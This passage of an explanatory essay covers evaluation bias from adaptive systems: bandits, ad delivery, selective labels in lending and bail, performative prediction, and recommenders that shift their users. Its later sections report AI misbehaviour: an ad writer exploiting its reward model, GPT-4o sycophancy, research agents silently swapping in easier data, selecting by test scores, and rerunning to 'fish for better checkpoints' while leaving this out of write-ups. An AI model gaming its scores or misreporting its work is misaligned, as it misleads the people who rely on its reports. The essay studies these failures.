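Much of the work from 2025 and 2026 changes the algorithm instead of the analysis, using an idea called stability that Lai and Wei introduced in 1982. An algorithm is stable if, in a long test, each option gets nearly the same number of users every time the test runs. Simple averages and ordinary confidence intervals then work in large samples without special weights. Without stability, according to *Avoiding the Price of Adaptivity* (2025), intervals that cover the worst case for personalized bandits must widen by a factor that grows with the length of the test and the number of user and option features.

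Only some popular algorithms are stable. Praharaj and Khamaru (2025), in *On Instability of Minimax Optimal Optimism-Based Bandit Algorithms*, compare several that pick the option with the highest plausible success rate. The standard one, UCB-1, is stable. A family of refinements with better worst-case performance is unstable, and in simulations their averages did not follow a bell curve. Praharaj and Khamaru suspect a basic conflict between stability and worst-case performance but leave open whether some algorithm could achieve both.

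Thompson sampling is stable when one option is clearly the best. When two are tied for best, early luck gives one of them more users, and the split between them can end up almost anywhere. Han (2026), in *Thompson sampling*, worked out how the number of users assigned to each option behaves in both cases. Ties matter because every test for a difference between two good options has to control false positives under the assumption that they are equal.

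Yan and Zhong (2026) proved in *Optimism Stabilizes Thompson Sampling for Adaptive Inference* that either of two changes restores stability for any number of options. The algorithm can add more randomness to its choices, or it can give a bonus to options with fewer users. Either change splits users about equally among tied options in the long run. In a simulation with six options, three of them tied for best, ordinary intervals had close to 95% coverage under both versions, but both sent somewhat more users to inferior options. A company that controls its own algorithm can make either change and let its analysts keep using standard software.

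The evidence for all these methods still comes mostly from mathematics and simulations. Song and colleagues reviewed 36 studies of adaptive designs in health research and found that no correction had become standard. Bias in the estimates was relevant in 35 of the studies, but only eight measured it. The coverage of intervals was relevant in 12, and five measured it.

### What an advertiser is missing

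The landscaper can use any of these methods on her own website, which can choose headlines at random and record the probability of each choice. On an ad platform, she doesn't have the probabilities these methods require. She knows that each homeowner in an A/B test had a 50% chance of being eligible for the water ad, but not the chance that an eligible homeowner would see it.

She also lacks user-level data. Weighting requires a record of each person's response, the ad they were shown and the probability that they would be shown it, but platforms report only totals for large groups.

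Many auctions may have no usable randomness to record. Bing's system normally picks the layout with the highest total score, so Bottou and colleagues had to add random numbers themselves. Meta, according to its published description, also awards each impression to the ad with the highest total value. The user, the ads and the bids together determine the winner, so every other ad has an assignment probability of zero. Delivery systems may explore at random during a learning phase, but they don't give advertisers those probabilities.

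Confidence sequences for simple averages don't need assignment probabilities, but they can't fix her ad test. They assume that each ad's viewers are drawn from the same population, and divergent delivery breaks that assumption. Her interval would be valid at every moment, but it would compare ads shown to different audiences instead of isolating the effect of the ads themselves.

A platform could fix much of this without releasing personal data. It could add a little randomness to the choice between an advertiser's two ads, record the probabilities, calculate the weighted totals and report only those totals. The Bing test suggests that modest randomization can cost little, although it varied the reserves rather than which of two ads a person saw.

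## AI systems whose decisions determine which outcomes are recorded

Many AI systems make decisions that determine whether an outcome is recorded, and developers then use the recorded outcomes to score the system or train its next version. For example, a lender that rejects an applicant never finds out whether that person would have repaid, whereas an ad platform that withholds an ad can still find out whether the person buys.

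These systems share some of the problems of ad tests. The system selects cases by predicting how they will turn out, so the cases with known outcomes are not a fair sample, and retraining on them can change which cases it selects next. But an ad test at least begins by splitting users at random between two ads, while a lender usually has one system, one set of records and no random split. The lender's own approval rule is enough to produce a bias, even without an auction or competing bids.

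### Selective labels

Researchers call outcomes selective labels when they are recorded only for the cases a decision-maker selected. *The Selective Labels Problem*, a 2017 paper by Himabindu Lakkaraju and colleagues, gives the example of bail, where a court finds out who would miss a hearing only among the defendants the judge releases.

Suppose 1,000 people apply for a loan. Half belong to a group that repays 95% of the time and half to a group that repays 70% of the time. The lender approves everyone in the safer group and a tenth of the riskier one.

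| | Applicants | Would repay if approved | Approved | Approved and repaid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safer group | 500 | 475 | 500 | 475 |
| Riskier group | 500 | 350 | 50 | 35 |
| Total | 1,000 | 825 (82.5%) | 550 | 510 (92.7%) |

The 92.7% figure is correct for the loans the lender made, but a lender would be wrong to conclude from it that approving everyone would be safe.

Suppose a software company offers a rival system that would approve 400 people from the safer group and 300 from the riskier one. The records contain outcomes for all 400 safer applicants but only about 30 of the riskier ones. Borrowers repaid about 401 of those 430 loans, or 93.3%, so the rival looks slightly better than the current system. But if the lender adopted it, borrowers would repay 590 of 700 loans, or 84.3%.

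The records can also fail to show that another system is better. Of the 450 people the lender rejected, 315 would have repaid. A rival system that could identify them would be valuable, but there are no repayment records to prove it.

If the lender had chosen its 50 riskier borrowers by lottery, inverse-probability weighting would count each of them as ten people and give the correct estimate of 82.5% for all applicants. But a loan officer may have picked the 50 after interviews that nobody recorded. They might then repay at 90%, while the people the officer turned away would have repaid at 68%. Counting each borrower as ten would give a repayment rate of 90% for the whole riskier group instead of 70%.

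The gaps in real records can be much larger. *Hidden Tails* (2026) uses 2012 data from the US online lender LendingClub, with 53,367 loans and 337,277 rejected applications. About 16% of the loans defaulted. If LendingClub had funded every application, the default rate could have been anywhere from 2%, if none of the rejected applicants had defaulted, to 89%, if all of them had. The repayment records alone cannot narrow that range.

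Lenders often use reject inference to try to estimate how rejected applicants would have behaved. *The price of a weak shadow variable* (2026) re-examines data from a German bank that accepted 4,000 of 9,780 applications and saw 169 defaults. Its author helped apply a statistical correction to the same data in 2013, but now argues that the data can't identify what the correction is supposed to correct for.

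### Approving a random slice

A lender can get the missing information by approving a small random share of the people it would otherwise reject. If the lender in the example approved a random 45 of its 450 rejected applicants, its estimate of the rejected group's repayment rate would have a typical random error of about 7 percentage points. For a lender with ten times as many applicants, the error would be about 2 points. The rival system would also approve about 27 of the 45, which is enough to score that system roughly. About three in ten of these extra loans would go unpaid.

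Monedo, a company that made small loans in Spain, approved 1,967 loans at random as an experiment. *Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) reports that 66% of them went bad, meaning that the borrower fell behind for at least three months in a row, compared with 39% of 39,579 loans approved in the usual way. Monedo normally accepted 20% to 40% of applicants. If the random and ordinary loans came from similar pools of applicants, these figures imply that, at a 30% acceptance rate, about 78% of rejected applicants would have been bad risks.

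The random loans also let the researchers, three of whom had worked at Monedo, test several ways of scoring a credit model without using random loans. The score was how often the model ranked a bad loan as riskier than a good one. Guessing gives 0.5, and the model's true score was about 0.80. Estimates based only on accepted loans missed the true score by about 0.12. Reweighting the accepted loans to resemble all applicants did no better, with an error of 0.13.

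A third method's estimate was off by only 0.01. The method gives each rejected applicant a probability of default based on earlier scores, simulates their outcomes many times, and averages the model's performance over accepted and rejected applicants together. The result depends on those probabilities, but in simulations even badly distorted probabilities gave better estimates than ignoring rejected applicants.

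Using inferred outcomes to train a better model helped much less. The best method reduced the share of bad loans among those the model would approve from 23.9% to 22.1%. All these results come from one lender with an unusually high rate of bad loans, so the errors may be larger or smaller at a bank whose customers nearly all repay.

### Bail decisions and the defendants judges jailed

US judges decide whether to jail defendants before trial partly by predicting what the defendants would do if released. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) wanted to know whether an algorithm would choose better, but they had crime outcomes only for people whom judges had released. A court can't easily release a random set of defendants to see who commits crimes, so they used differences between judges.

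One of their methods relies on courts assigning cases to judges almost at random, so that strict and lenient judges see similar defendants. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of every 100 defendants and a strict judge releases 80. The algorithm picks the ten riskiest of the lenient judge's 90 to jail. That leaves 80 people with known outcomes, whom the researchers can compare with the strict judge's 80. If the algorithm's 80 commit fewer crimes, it chose the extra ten better than the strict judge did.

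The comparison somewhat favors the algorithm, because the lenient judge has already jailed ten people, perhaps for reasons the data don't include. It also works only for testing what happens when a court jails more people than the lenient judge did. To predict what would happen if a court released people whom even lenient judges jailed, researchers have to make assumptions about defendants whose behavior nobody observed.

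In a policy simulation, Kleinberg and colleagues found that the algorithm could reduce crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or reduce jailing by up to 41.9% without more crime. They also found that it could reduce every category of crime, including violent crime, while narrowing racial disparities. Even at the same jailing rate, the algorithm would release some people whom judges jailed, so these figures depend partly on assumptions about what those people would have done if released. A judge may also care about things the algorithm doesn't predict, in which case a test of prediction alone would understate how well the judge decides.

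Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied judges who received an algorithm's recommendations. They used methods designed for selectively observed outcomes and found that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. This finding makes it less likely that judges' private information explains the earlier result, though some judges may still know something useful.

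If the decision-maker acts on unrecorded information, the data may give only a range for how well an algorithm would perform. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) analyzes this case for certain measures of error. To get a single estimate, the paper assumes that the recorded traits account for who was selected and that every type of person had some chance of selection.

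### When a prediction changes the outcome

Even complete records can mislead if the prediction affects the outcome. A bank that predicts a high risk of default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call such predictions performative. They score a model on the data that appear once people act on its predictions:

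*PR(θ) = average of ℓ(Z; θ) over cases Z drawn from D(θ)*

Here θ stands for the model's settings, Z is one case with its outcome, and ℓ is the loss, a measure of how wrong the model is about that case. D(θ) is the mix of cases that arises when the model is in use, and PR(θ) is the model's performative risk. Because ℓ and D both depend on θ, changing the model changes both its predictions and the data used to judge them.

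A model is performatively stable if no other model would do better on the data that result from deploying it, so retraining on those data returns the same model. A model is performatively optimal if it has the lowest performative risk, where each model is judged on the data that its own deployment would produce.

Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a biased coin whose bias depends partly on the prediction, and the same formulas work for borrowers. Suppose a lender sees equal numbers of two types of borrower. If predictions had no effect, 70% of the safer type and 30% of the riskier type would repay. For every 10 points the lender's prediction is above or below 50%, the real repayment rate rises or falls by 2 points, because people with good scores get cheaper loans. The loss is the squared difference between the prediction and the outcome, which is 1 for repayment and 0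 for default.

| Model | Predicted repayment, safer type | Actual repayment, safer type | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained before launch | 70% | 74% | 0.194 |
| Stable | 75% | 75% | 0.188 |
| Optimal | 83% | 77% | 0.183 |

Retraining takes the prediction from 70% to 74%, then to 74.8%, and it soon settles at 75%. Prediction and outcome then agree, so the lender has no reason to change anything. Yet predicting 83% would give a lower average loss, because the exaggerated prediction pushes the two types of borrower further apart and makes their behavior easier to predict. That model is optimal only in the sense that it has the lowest loss. It may leave borrowers worse off, because it also makes the riskier type less likely to repay.

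*Dissecting Performative Prediction*, a survey of the field by Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026), explains why it is much easier to check that a model is stable than that it is optimal. The developer can check stability using only the data that the model produces. To show that the model is optimal, the developer must know what would have happened under every other model, including those nobody has used. A system can therefore get good results on its own records even when a much better alternative exists.

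Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining reaches a stable model if the loss function is well behaved and people's responses to small changes in the model are limited. Under similar conditions, stable and optimal models are close together, but how close depends on how strongly people respond. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives an example in which retraining settles on the model with the highest performative risk.

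A prediction can also look wrong because people acted on it and changed the outcome. Kehrenberg and colleagues give the example of some US school districts that predict which students are unlikely to graduate and give them extra help. If the help works, students with low predicted chances graduate. An evaluator who only compared predictions with outcomes would then rate the system lower because the help had worked.

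### Retraining on approved cases only

*Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) proves that a system retrained only on the cases it approved can end up as far from the model it would learn with complete data as its settings allow. Most other work on performative prediction assumes that the developer sees every outcome.

The proof uses a case in which every outcome is positive. For example, a lender might have 1,000 loan applicants who would all repay, 900 of them renters and 100 homeowners. Its model has one adjustable setting, a preference for homeowners over renters, which ranges from zero to a maximum. If the lender starts with even a slight preference, it approves only homeowners. They all repay, so retraining raises the preference to the maximum. With everyone's outcomes, retraining would have reduced it to zero. The error comes entirely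 from the missing outcomes, since no applicant changes their behavior in response to the model.

Valdrighi and colleagues propose using the actual outcomes for approved applicants and a pessimistic calculation for rejected ones. The developer specifies a range for each rejected applicant's chance of repaying, and the method trains the model against roughly the worst case in that range. They prove that this keeps the model within a bounded distance of the stable model it would reach with complete data. In simulated lending, the method performed almost as well as retraining on everyone's outcomes.

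The guarantee fails if a range is too narrow to include the true value. A range from 0% to 100% is always correct, but it may leave the model far from the stable one. Making some approvals at random could provide evidence for better ranges.

### Scoring better by changing the users

A recommendation system that must predict clicks can improve its accuracy by learning more about its users, but also by making them easier to predict or driving the unpredictable ones away. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, use the term auto-induced distributional shift for a change that an algorithm causes in its own inputs. Such a shift can be desirable, as when a collision warning helps drivers avoid crashes. But a learning algorithm may exploit the shift to raise its score when its designers wanted only better predictions.

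Krueger and colleagues call an incentive hidden when a behavior would raise the learner's score but the training method doesn't lead the learner to adopt it. They built two small tests to find out when training leads a learner to act on a previously hidden incentive.

In one test, a learner repeatedly predicts two random numbers that each average zero. The intended answer is zero for both, but if the learner predicts more than 0.5 for the first number, the second becomes perfectly predictable in the next round. If each number has a variance of 1, always predicting zero gives an average total squared error of 2 per round. Always predicting slightly more than 0.5 for the first number adds about 0.25 to its error but lets the learner predict the second without error, which reduces the total to about 1.25.

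In the other test, a learner plays a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. Cooperating lowers its score by half a point in the current round and raises it by a full point in the next. The designers set the learner to maximize only its current-round score, so it should never cooperate.

Ordinary training methods almost always passed these tests. Learners failed more often when the researchers added population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best. A learner that made its own later rounds easier scored well and got copied, even though its basic training rule ignored the future. Failures were more common with larger populations and more frequent copying. They also occurred without population-based training. In the prisoner's dilemma, Q-learning, a standard method also set to ignore the future, settled on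 mostly cooperating in three of five runs.

The researchers then simulated a news recommender. Showing users an article increased their interest in its topic, and how much the top article interested them affected how likely they were to return. Population-based training improved accuracy faster than ordinary training. It also changed users' interests faster and by a larger amount, and changed the mix of users faster. After a few hundred steps, usually only one type of user remained. Among recommenders with over 60% accuracy, those with population-based training had shifted their users more than equally accurate ones without it.

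To remedy this, Krueger and colleagues proposed context swapping, which rotates learners among separate copies of the environment. A learner that makes one copy easier to predict soon moves on, and another learner gets the benefit. Context swapping reduced the unwanted behavior to nearly the level of ordinary training in the small tests, but it didn't work well in the simulated recommender, possibly because the copies all drift in similar ways, so a learner moves from one group of altered users to another.

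The experiments show that changing the training method can alter how a system raises its score, even if the score is calculated the same way. They don't show that real recommenders behave this way. The simulated users changed because the researchers programmed them to, and the recommender was a very small neural network. Copying whichever learner scores best is enough to produce the results, without any intention to manipulate.

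*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022) tries a different remedy, penalizing the recommender for shifting users' preferences. In one simulated comparison, a recommender without the penalty scored 7.49 by the preferences its users ended up with but −0.08 by the preferences they started with. With the penalty, the scores were 5.28 and 6.21. An evaluator who used only the final preferences would choose the recommender without the penalty, even though it served users' original preferences worse.

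But people's tastes also change for good reasons. Krueger and colleagues prefer to remove the incentive to change users without adding one to keep them the same, because a system shouldn't block changes that come from good arguments or evidence. A penalty on changes in taste pushes the recommender to preserve some baseline, so whoever chooses the baseline has to judge how users ought to develop.

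### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model behind ChatGPT. The update caused the model to flatter users and agree with them too readily, which researchers call sycophancy. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model also validated doubts, fueled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI finished releasing the update on April 25 and began withdrawing it on April 28.

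The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an extra reward signal in training, which made the model more likely to give the kinds of replies users rated highly. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

| Check before release | Result | What it missed |
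|---|---|---|
| Offline tests on prepared questions | Generally good | They weren't broad or deep enough to detect sycophancy |
| A/B test with a small share of users | Users seemed to like the new model | The measures didn't capture sycophancy in enough detail |
| Hands-on testing by experts | Some felt the behavior was slightly off | Nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy |

OpenAI's A/B tests use measures such as thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. Ratings influenced both the training and the test, so a model that had learned to win approval could be expected to do well. Nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that the groups were unequal, as they can be in an ad test. The test may have correctly measured what people liked in the moment without recording whether a reply was honest or led to a bad decision.

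OpenAI's metrics for the update were positive, but its testers were uneasy. The company released the update because of the users' response and later wrote that "this was the wrong call". Its earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said that the company had relied too much on short-term feedback and planned to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. Long-term satisfaction is also an imperfect measure, because a person can remain satisfied with bad advice.

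After the withdrawal, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and consider problems such as deception, unreliability and poor personality as reasons to block a release, even when A/B results look good. It also planned to give expert testing more weight, improve its offline and A/B tests, and sometimes let volunteers try a model before launch.

OpenAI's account describes the decision in unusual detail but includes no test scores or user ratings. OpenAI called its explanation of the causes an early assessment, and outsiders can't tell how much the thumbs ratings contributed compared with the other changes. The case is strong evidence that a favorable A/B test can miss a serious fault, but weaker evidence about which part of training caused the fault.

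### Driving records used as safety comparisons

Records that nobody designed as an experiment are even harder to use for comparisons. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) discusses the reports that companies testing automated cars file with US regulators. California has required companies to report test mileage and disengagements (occasions when a car leaves automated mode, for example because the test driver takes over). People sometimes use these reports to rank companies, although the state doesn't intend them for that.

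Suppose two companies use identical software that disengages once per 1,000 miles on quiet roads and ten times per 1,000 miles downtown. Each company drives 10,000 miles. The one that drives 90% of its miles on quiet roads reports 19 disengagements, and the one that drives 90% downtown reports 91. The second company looks almost five times worse because of where it tested. A company could also reduce its count by telling drivers to take over less often, which might make the tests more dangerous.

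The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the US road safety regulator, collects reports of crashes involving automated driving. Some reports are incomplete or unverified, several can describe the same crash, and companies differ in how much they can learn about a crash. The reports also don't adjust for mileage, so a company with more cars on the road will tend to have more crashes even if each car is safer.

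Lin and colleagues see stronger evidence in a study of 7.14 million miles that Waymo cars drove without a human driver, because it compares their crashes per mile with estimates for human drivers. The comparison is sound only if those estimates cover similar roads and conditions. Severe crashes are so rare that showing a difference in their rate takes hundreds of millions of miles. Waymo holds the detailed records and has an interest in the result, so outside researchers need access to those records, or at least a full account of how Waymo used them, to check its conclusions.

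As a safeguard, Lin and colleagues propose an "evaluation contract", a written statement of the claim an evaluator wants to make and the evidence it requires. For a claim that one system is safer than another, the contract would define safety, the miles and conditions to compare, how each event gets into the records, and who can inspect the data. They don't test the idea or rank any systems. The contract's most practical requirement is to decide before launch what to record, because a company that didn't log which roads its cars used may be unable to reconstruct this later.

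## AI agents that choose and report their own tests

Some AI systems now produce a piece of work, choose how to test it and write up the result, unlike automated cars, which don't write their own safety reports. In advertising, a platform that already picks the viewers and reports their responses can now write the ad too.

Meta has offered a Text Generation tool since November 2023. An advertiser enters one version of an ad's text, and a language model suggests others. The advertiser can edit or ignore the suggestions and run up to five versions at once. Meta's delivery system shows the best-performing versions more often. Google's Performance Max campaigns assemble ads from text and images that the advertiser supplies or Google's AI generates, and automate the bidding and the choice of viewers. In *Meta Ads*, DeFazio (2026) advises marketers to vary their messages, formats and offers so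 that Meta has more combinations to match with different audiences.

Pinterest picks a version of the ad for each user. *PinDCO* (Hao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that scores each combination of image, title and layout by how much it should raise the chance of a click. Casual browsers often respond to ads that blend in with other posts, while people close to buying tend to want product details. The system raised the click rate on ads by 3.09%. Divergent delivery is the purpose of this product, so an advertiser can't compare the versions by their totals.

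Pinterest also sometimes overrides the model's choice at random, because the model learns more from viewers it didn't select. If it did so 5% of the time with four versions, every version would have at least a 1.25% chance of reaching any user who is due to see the ad. Analysts need recorded chances like this to reweight the results. Hao and colleagues use the random showings to train the model, and don't describe using them to give advertisers a fair comparison.

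### Training an ad writer on clicks

Meta trained its first text generator to imitate examples of good ads, and trained its successor, AdLlama, on how real ads had performed. Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues (2025), all current or former Meta employees, describe how they trained AdLlama and tested it on advertisers in *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning*.

The training data came from an older tool that let advertisers enter several human-written texts for one ad. The image, title and targeting stayed the same, so the researchers could pair two texts and label the one with more clicks per view as the better one. They collected about 7 million pairs, using only texts with at least 2,000 views. From these they trained a reward model, which gives each text a score so that:

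*chance that text 1 gets the higher click rate = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(score of text 2 − score of text 1))*

Equal scores mean a 50% chance, and a one-point lead means 73%. The researchers then trained the ad writer to produce high-scoring texts, penalizing it for long texts and for differing too much from the original model.

A difference in click rate between matched pairs can come from the audience as well as the text, because the older tool also optimized delivery during its tests, and two texts with the same targeting settings can still reach different people. Jiang and colleagues therefore go too far when they say the pairs let them attribute the difference directly to the text. If chance early results lead the tool to show the better text to less responsive people, as happened with the landscaper's beauty ad, the pair trains the reward model to score the worse text higher. The distortion may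 be small for text, since Ali and colleagues found that changing an ad's words had little effect on the mix of men and women who saw it.

Chance also causes errors in the labels. If two texts have true click rates of 3.1% and 3.3% and each gets 2,000 views, the worse one will win more than a third of the time. The reward model picked the winner in about 57% of new pairs, a modest result, but no model could predict the part of the labels that was due to chance.

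The ad writer also learned to exploit the reward model's mistakes. After enough training, its scores kept rising while its texts became repetitive or irrelevant. The researchers used a small number of human ratings and a second reward model, trained on different data, to choose an earlier version of the writer.

### What the AdLlama experiment measured

The test ran for ten weeks from February 16, 2024. Meta randomly gave 34,849 US advertisers either AdLlama or an imitation model.

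| | Imitation model | AdLlama |
|---|---|---|
| Advertisers | 17,632 | 17,217 |
| Clicks per view, all ads pooled | 3.04% | 3.44% |
| Clicks per view, adjusted for advertisers' history and other traits | About 3.1% | About 3.3% |
| Ad versions created per advertiser | 16.8 | 19.9 |

The adjusted increase is 6.7% (p = 0.03), with a 95% interval from roughly 1% to 13%. The pooled increase is 13%, so it is clearer that there was some improvement than how large it was.

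Randomizing by advertiser avoids the main fault of an ordinary ad test, because each advertiser keeps the same model whatever the delivery system does. In each group, the researchers counted every new ad that sought a response, including those that used none of the AI's suggestions. Their results include the effects of delivery, and the comparison remains fair for advertisers who will use the tool with Meta's delivery system.

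But it doesn't show that AdLlama writes better sentences. Advertisers using it created 18.5% more versions, and having more versions to choose from might alone have let the delivery system raise the click rate. The experiment also scored the model on clicks, the measure used to train it. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that clicks stand in for purchases, which are too rare to measure as precisely. Like the thumbs-up ratings in the GPT-4o case, clicks could rise without customers getting more of what they want.

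The two groups also bid against each other in the same auctions. Some of AdLlama's extra clicks could have been taken from the other advertisers, and if so, the gain would shrink once everyone had the tool. The number of views per advertiser didn't change detectably, which is mildly reassuring.

AdLlama had a single round of training on texts written by people. Jiang and colleagues suggest that later versions could learn continuously from the performance of AI-written ads. The model would then generate its own training examples, which would be scored by the responses of whichever users the delivery system selected to see them.

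### How research agents pick their evidence

An AI agent that does machine-learning research has more freedom than an ad writer, because it may choose the datasets, the measure of success and which of its many runs to report. In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) tested how two open-source systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, use that freedom. They invented a puzzle about sequences of colored shapes so that neither system could have been trained on it, then changed one condition at a time.

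In the first test, the systems had to pick four of 20 datasets and could judge each one's difficulty only from the best previous score on it. Agent Laboratory picked the first four on the list 82% of the time, whatever they were. The AI Scientist v2 chose from the easiest fifth 47% of the time when it could see the previous scores and 18% of the time when it couldn't.

The second test checked whether the systems cheated with test data. The researchers randomly flipped 20% or 30% of the test labels, so a method that hadn't trained on the test data couldn't be expected to score above 80% or 70%. They found no sign that either system had trained on the test data, but The AI Scientist v2 reported 100% in three of 20 runs. In several runs, it had replaced the supplied data with an easier dataset of its own or used only part of the supplied data, and the finished paper sometimes didn't mention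 this. Agent Laboratory did the same in two runs without disclosing it.

A third test offered two equally valid measures, one of which was made to show worse results. Neither system consistently picked the one with better results. Agent Laboratory's choice depended mostly on which measure came first in its instructions, and The AI Scientist v2 often substituted a measure of its own.

The clearest fault was in how the systems chose which experiment to pursue or report. Proper practice is to choose using training and validation data, then use the test data once, at the end. Luo and colleagues gave each system five finished experiments, ranked from best to worst on every measure. Then they reversed only the test scores, so that the experiment with the best validation score had the worst test score. A system that did not use test scores would have made the same choices as before the reversal.

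| Rank on training and validation data | Agent Laboratory, original scores | Agent Laboratory, test scores reversed | AI Scientist v2, original scores | AI Scientist v2, test scores reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 78.5% | 43.5% | 82% | 31.5% |
| Second to fourth | 20.5% | 46.5% | 18% | 19.5% |
| Worst | 1% | 10% | 0% | 49% |

Choosing the method with the highest test score inflates the reported result, even if nobody intends it. Suppose ten methods are all right 70% of the time, and an agent tries each on its own set of 1,000 questions. Luck will typically move a score by about 1.4 points, and the highest of the ten scores will average about 72.2%. On new questions, the method with that score would average 70%.

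Both systems are old by the standards of late 2026 and ran on 2025 models. A better model wouldn't automatically fix the selection fault, because in both systems the part that judges experiments has access to the test scores.

### Newer agents and overstated results

A newer study, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), found that AI agents knowingly exploited luck. In the evaluation, run by the research group Epoch AI, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 hours of computing on graphics chips to invent a training technique. Epoch compared the results with a recent human-invented technique that neither model had seen, in which an AI teaches itself from its earlier mistakes.

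Fable 5's technique brought no improvement. Sol's technique achieved 35% of the human method's gain on a generous reading, but it made training much slower. It achieved only 15% at equal training time and excluding gains from outside the task's rules. Sol also appears to have copied earlier methods.

When progress stalled, both models repeated nearly identical training runs until one happened to score well. Their transcripts show that they knew this would inflate the results. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model it was training). Its write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol's left them out. Both write-ups described the new mechanisms at length, though these mechanisms had little effect, and barely acknowledged the existing work behind them. Owen and Bye leave open how much of this was deliberate cheating and how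 much was confusion, but either way the write-ups alone would have misled a reader.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers, with six days and $3,000 of model use for each. The researchers who wrote those papers then graded the agents' work as if reviewing it for a leading conference. They gave one of the agents' papers 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

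The agents did all the engineering without help. They read the literature, repaired broken computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. Their judgment was much weaker. They started with reasonable ideas, but dropped the ambitious ones after small tests and wrote papers about the negative results. One agent concluded from a few failed signals that no useful signal existed, which its reviewer called "a huge leap".

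The agents could also choose whose criticism to trust. They sent drafts to several AI reviewing tools. Their own reviewing subagent never recommended acceptance, but one outside tool did for early drafts. Both agents gave too much weight to the outside tool's recommendation and cited it in their final reports. They answered deeper criticisms by adding caveats rather than changing the research.

Yet when Kirgis and colleagues read the logs and code, they found no significant hiding or misrepresentation of results. If anything, the agents gave up marketable claims too readily. The results may differ from Epoch's because its agents were trying to beat a number, while these were writing a paper. The models may also explain the difference, though nearly all the same failures of judgment recurred when one project was repeated with GPT-5.6 Sol. Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew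 that an AI had written the work. The graders had also already answered the questions in their own way.

Agents can speed up AI research a great deal even when their reports still need checking. In an assessment of Anthropic summarized in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the evaluation group METR estimates that AI capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, with a range from 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's own research work probably accounts for most of the acceleration. According to the news site The Decoder, Anthropic says that humans now make only a single-digit percentage of the decisions about direction in its incremental research. Checking agents' reports matters more as people make fewer of these decisions.

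### The chatbot leaderboard dispute

Developers can get the same advantage without an agent, by testing many versions of a model and publishing the score of only one. Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard, shows users answers from two unnamed models, asks which is better, and turns the votes into a score for each model. Singh, Nan and colleagues argued in *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) that a few large companies could test many private versions there and disclose only the score they liked. The researchers counted 27 private versions that Meta tested before releasing Llama 4.

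If 27 versions were equally good and each score had a typical random error of 10 points, the highest score would be about 20 points too high on average. If the versions differ in quality, picking the best is ordinary product development, and part of the released model's lead is real. New votes collected after the choice would separate luck from quality, because only the part of the lead due to luck would fade.

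The leaderboard's sampler, which selects the models for each comparison, creates a second advantage. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all the data, while 83 models with downloadable weights together received 30%. A company whose models appear more often sees more of users' questions and can train on them. In one experiment, training on such data raised a model's win rate on a related test by up to 112%. An AI judge scores that test, so the gain among human voters could be smaller.

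LMArena, which runs the leaderboard, disputed several of the figures and the simulations. It replied that any developer could submit more models, and that it published scores only for models the public could use. That rule stops a company from advertising the score of a model nobody can check, but it doesn't require the company to disclose how many versions it tried first. LMArena also said it would revise its sampling method. Earlier that month, it had tightened its policies after Meta entered a version of Llama 4 that was tuned for conversation and differed from the one it released.

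### Retraining a frozen submission

The simplest way to stop an agent from repeating a run and submitting the luckiest result is to have someone else do the final run. The agent submits its method as code and can't submit a trained checkpoint, so a lucky one doesn't help it. The evaluator freezes the code, trains a new model with it and scores that model on private data.

If chance moves the score of a training run by about 1 point, an agent that runs a useless method ten times and reports the best score will claim a gain of about 1.5 points. If the evaluator then trains four new models from the frozen code and averages their scores, the expected gain is zero, with a typical error of half a point.

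The main cost is computing. OpenRSI, a project that uses fixed checks to score research agents against human methods, lists three sample tasks that use between 5,815 and 20,864 hours of Nvidia H100 chip time per run. At an assumed $2 an hour, that is about $12,000 to $42,000. Retraining the final method may cost only part of that, but an evaluator has to do it several times to average out luck. Retraining also doesn't show whether the method is new, which Epoch's researchers had to determine by comparing the agents' methods with earlier work.

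### Data the agent never sees

Private test data protects against a slower kind of overfitting, in which an agent makes dozens of honest improvements that suit one particular test. *Agentic Data Engineering for LLMs* (Ding, Shen and colleagues, 2026) describes a research system that uses such data. Agents propose ways to choose training data, set rewards or order the training material, and they see a score after each experiment. When the search ends, the system picks the strategy with the best score, freezes the trained model and tests it on data not used in the search.

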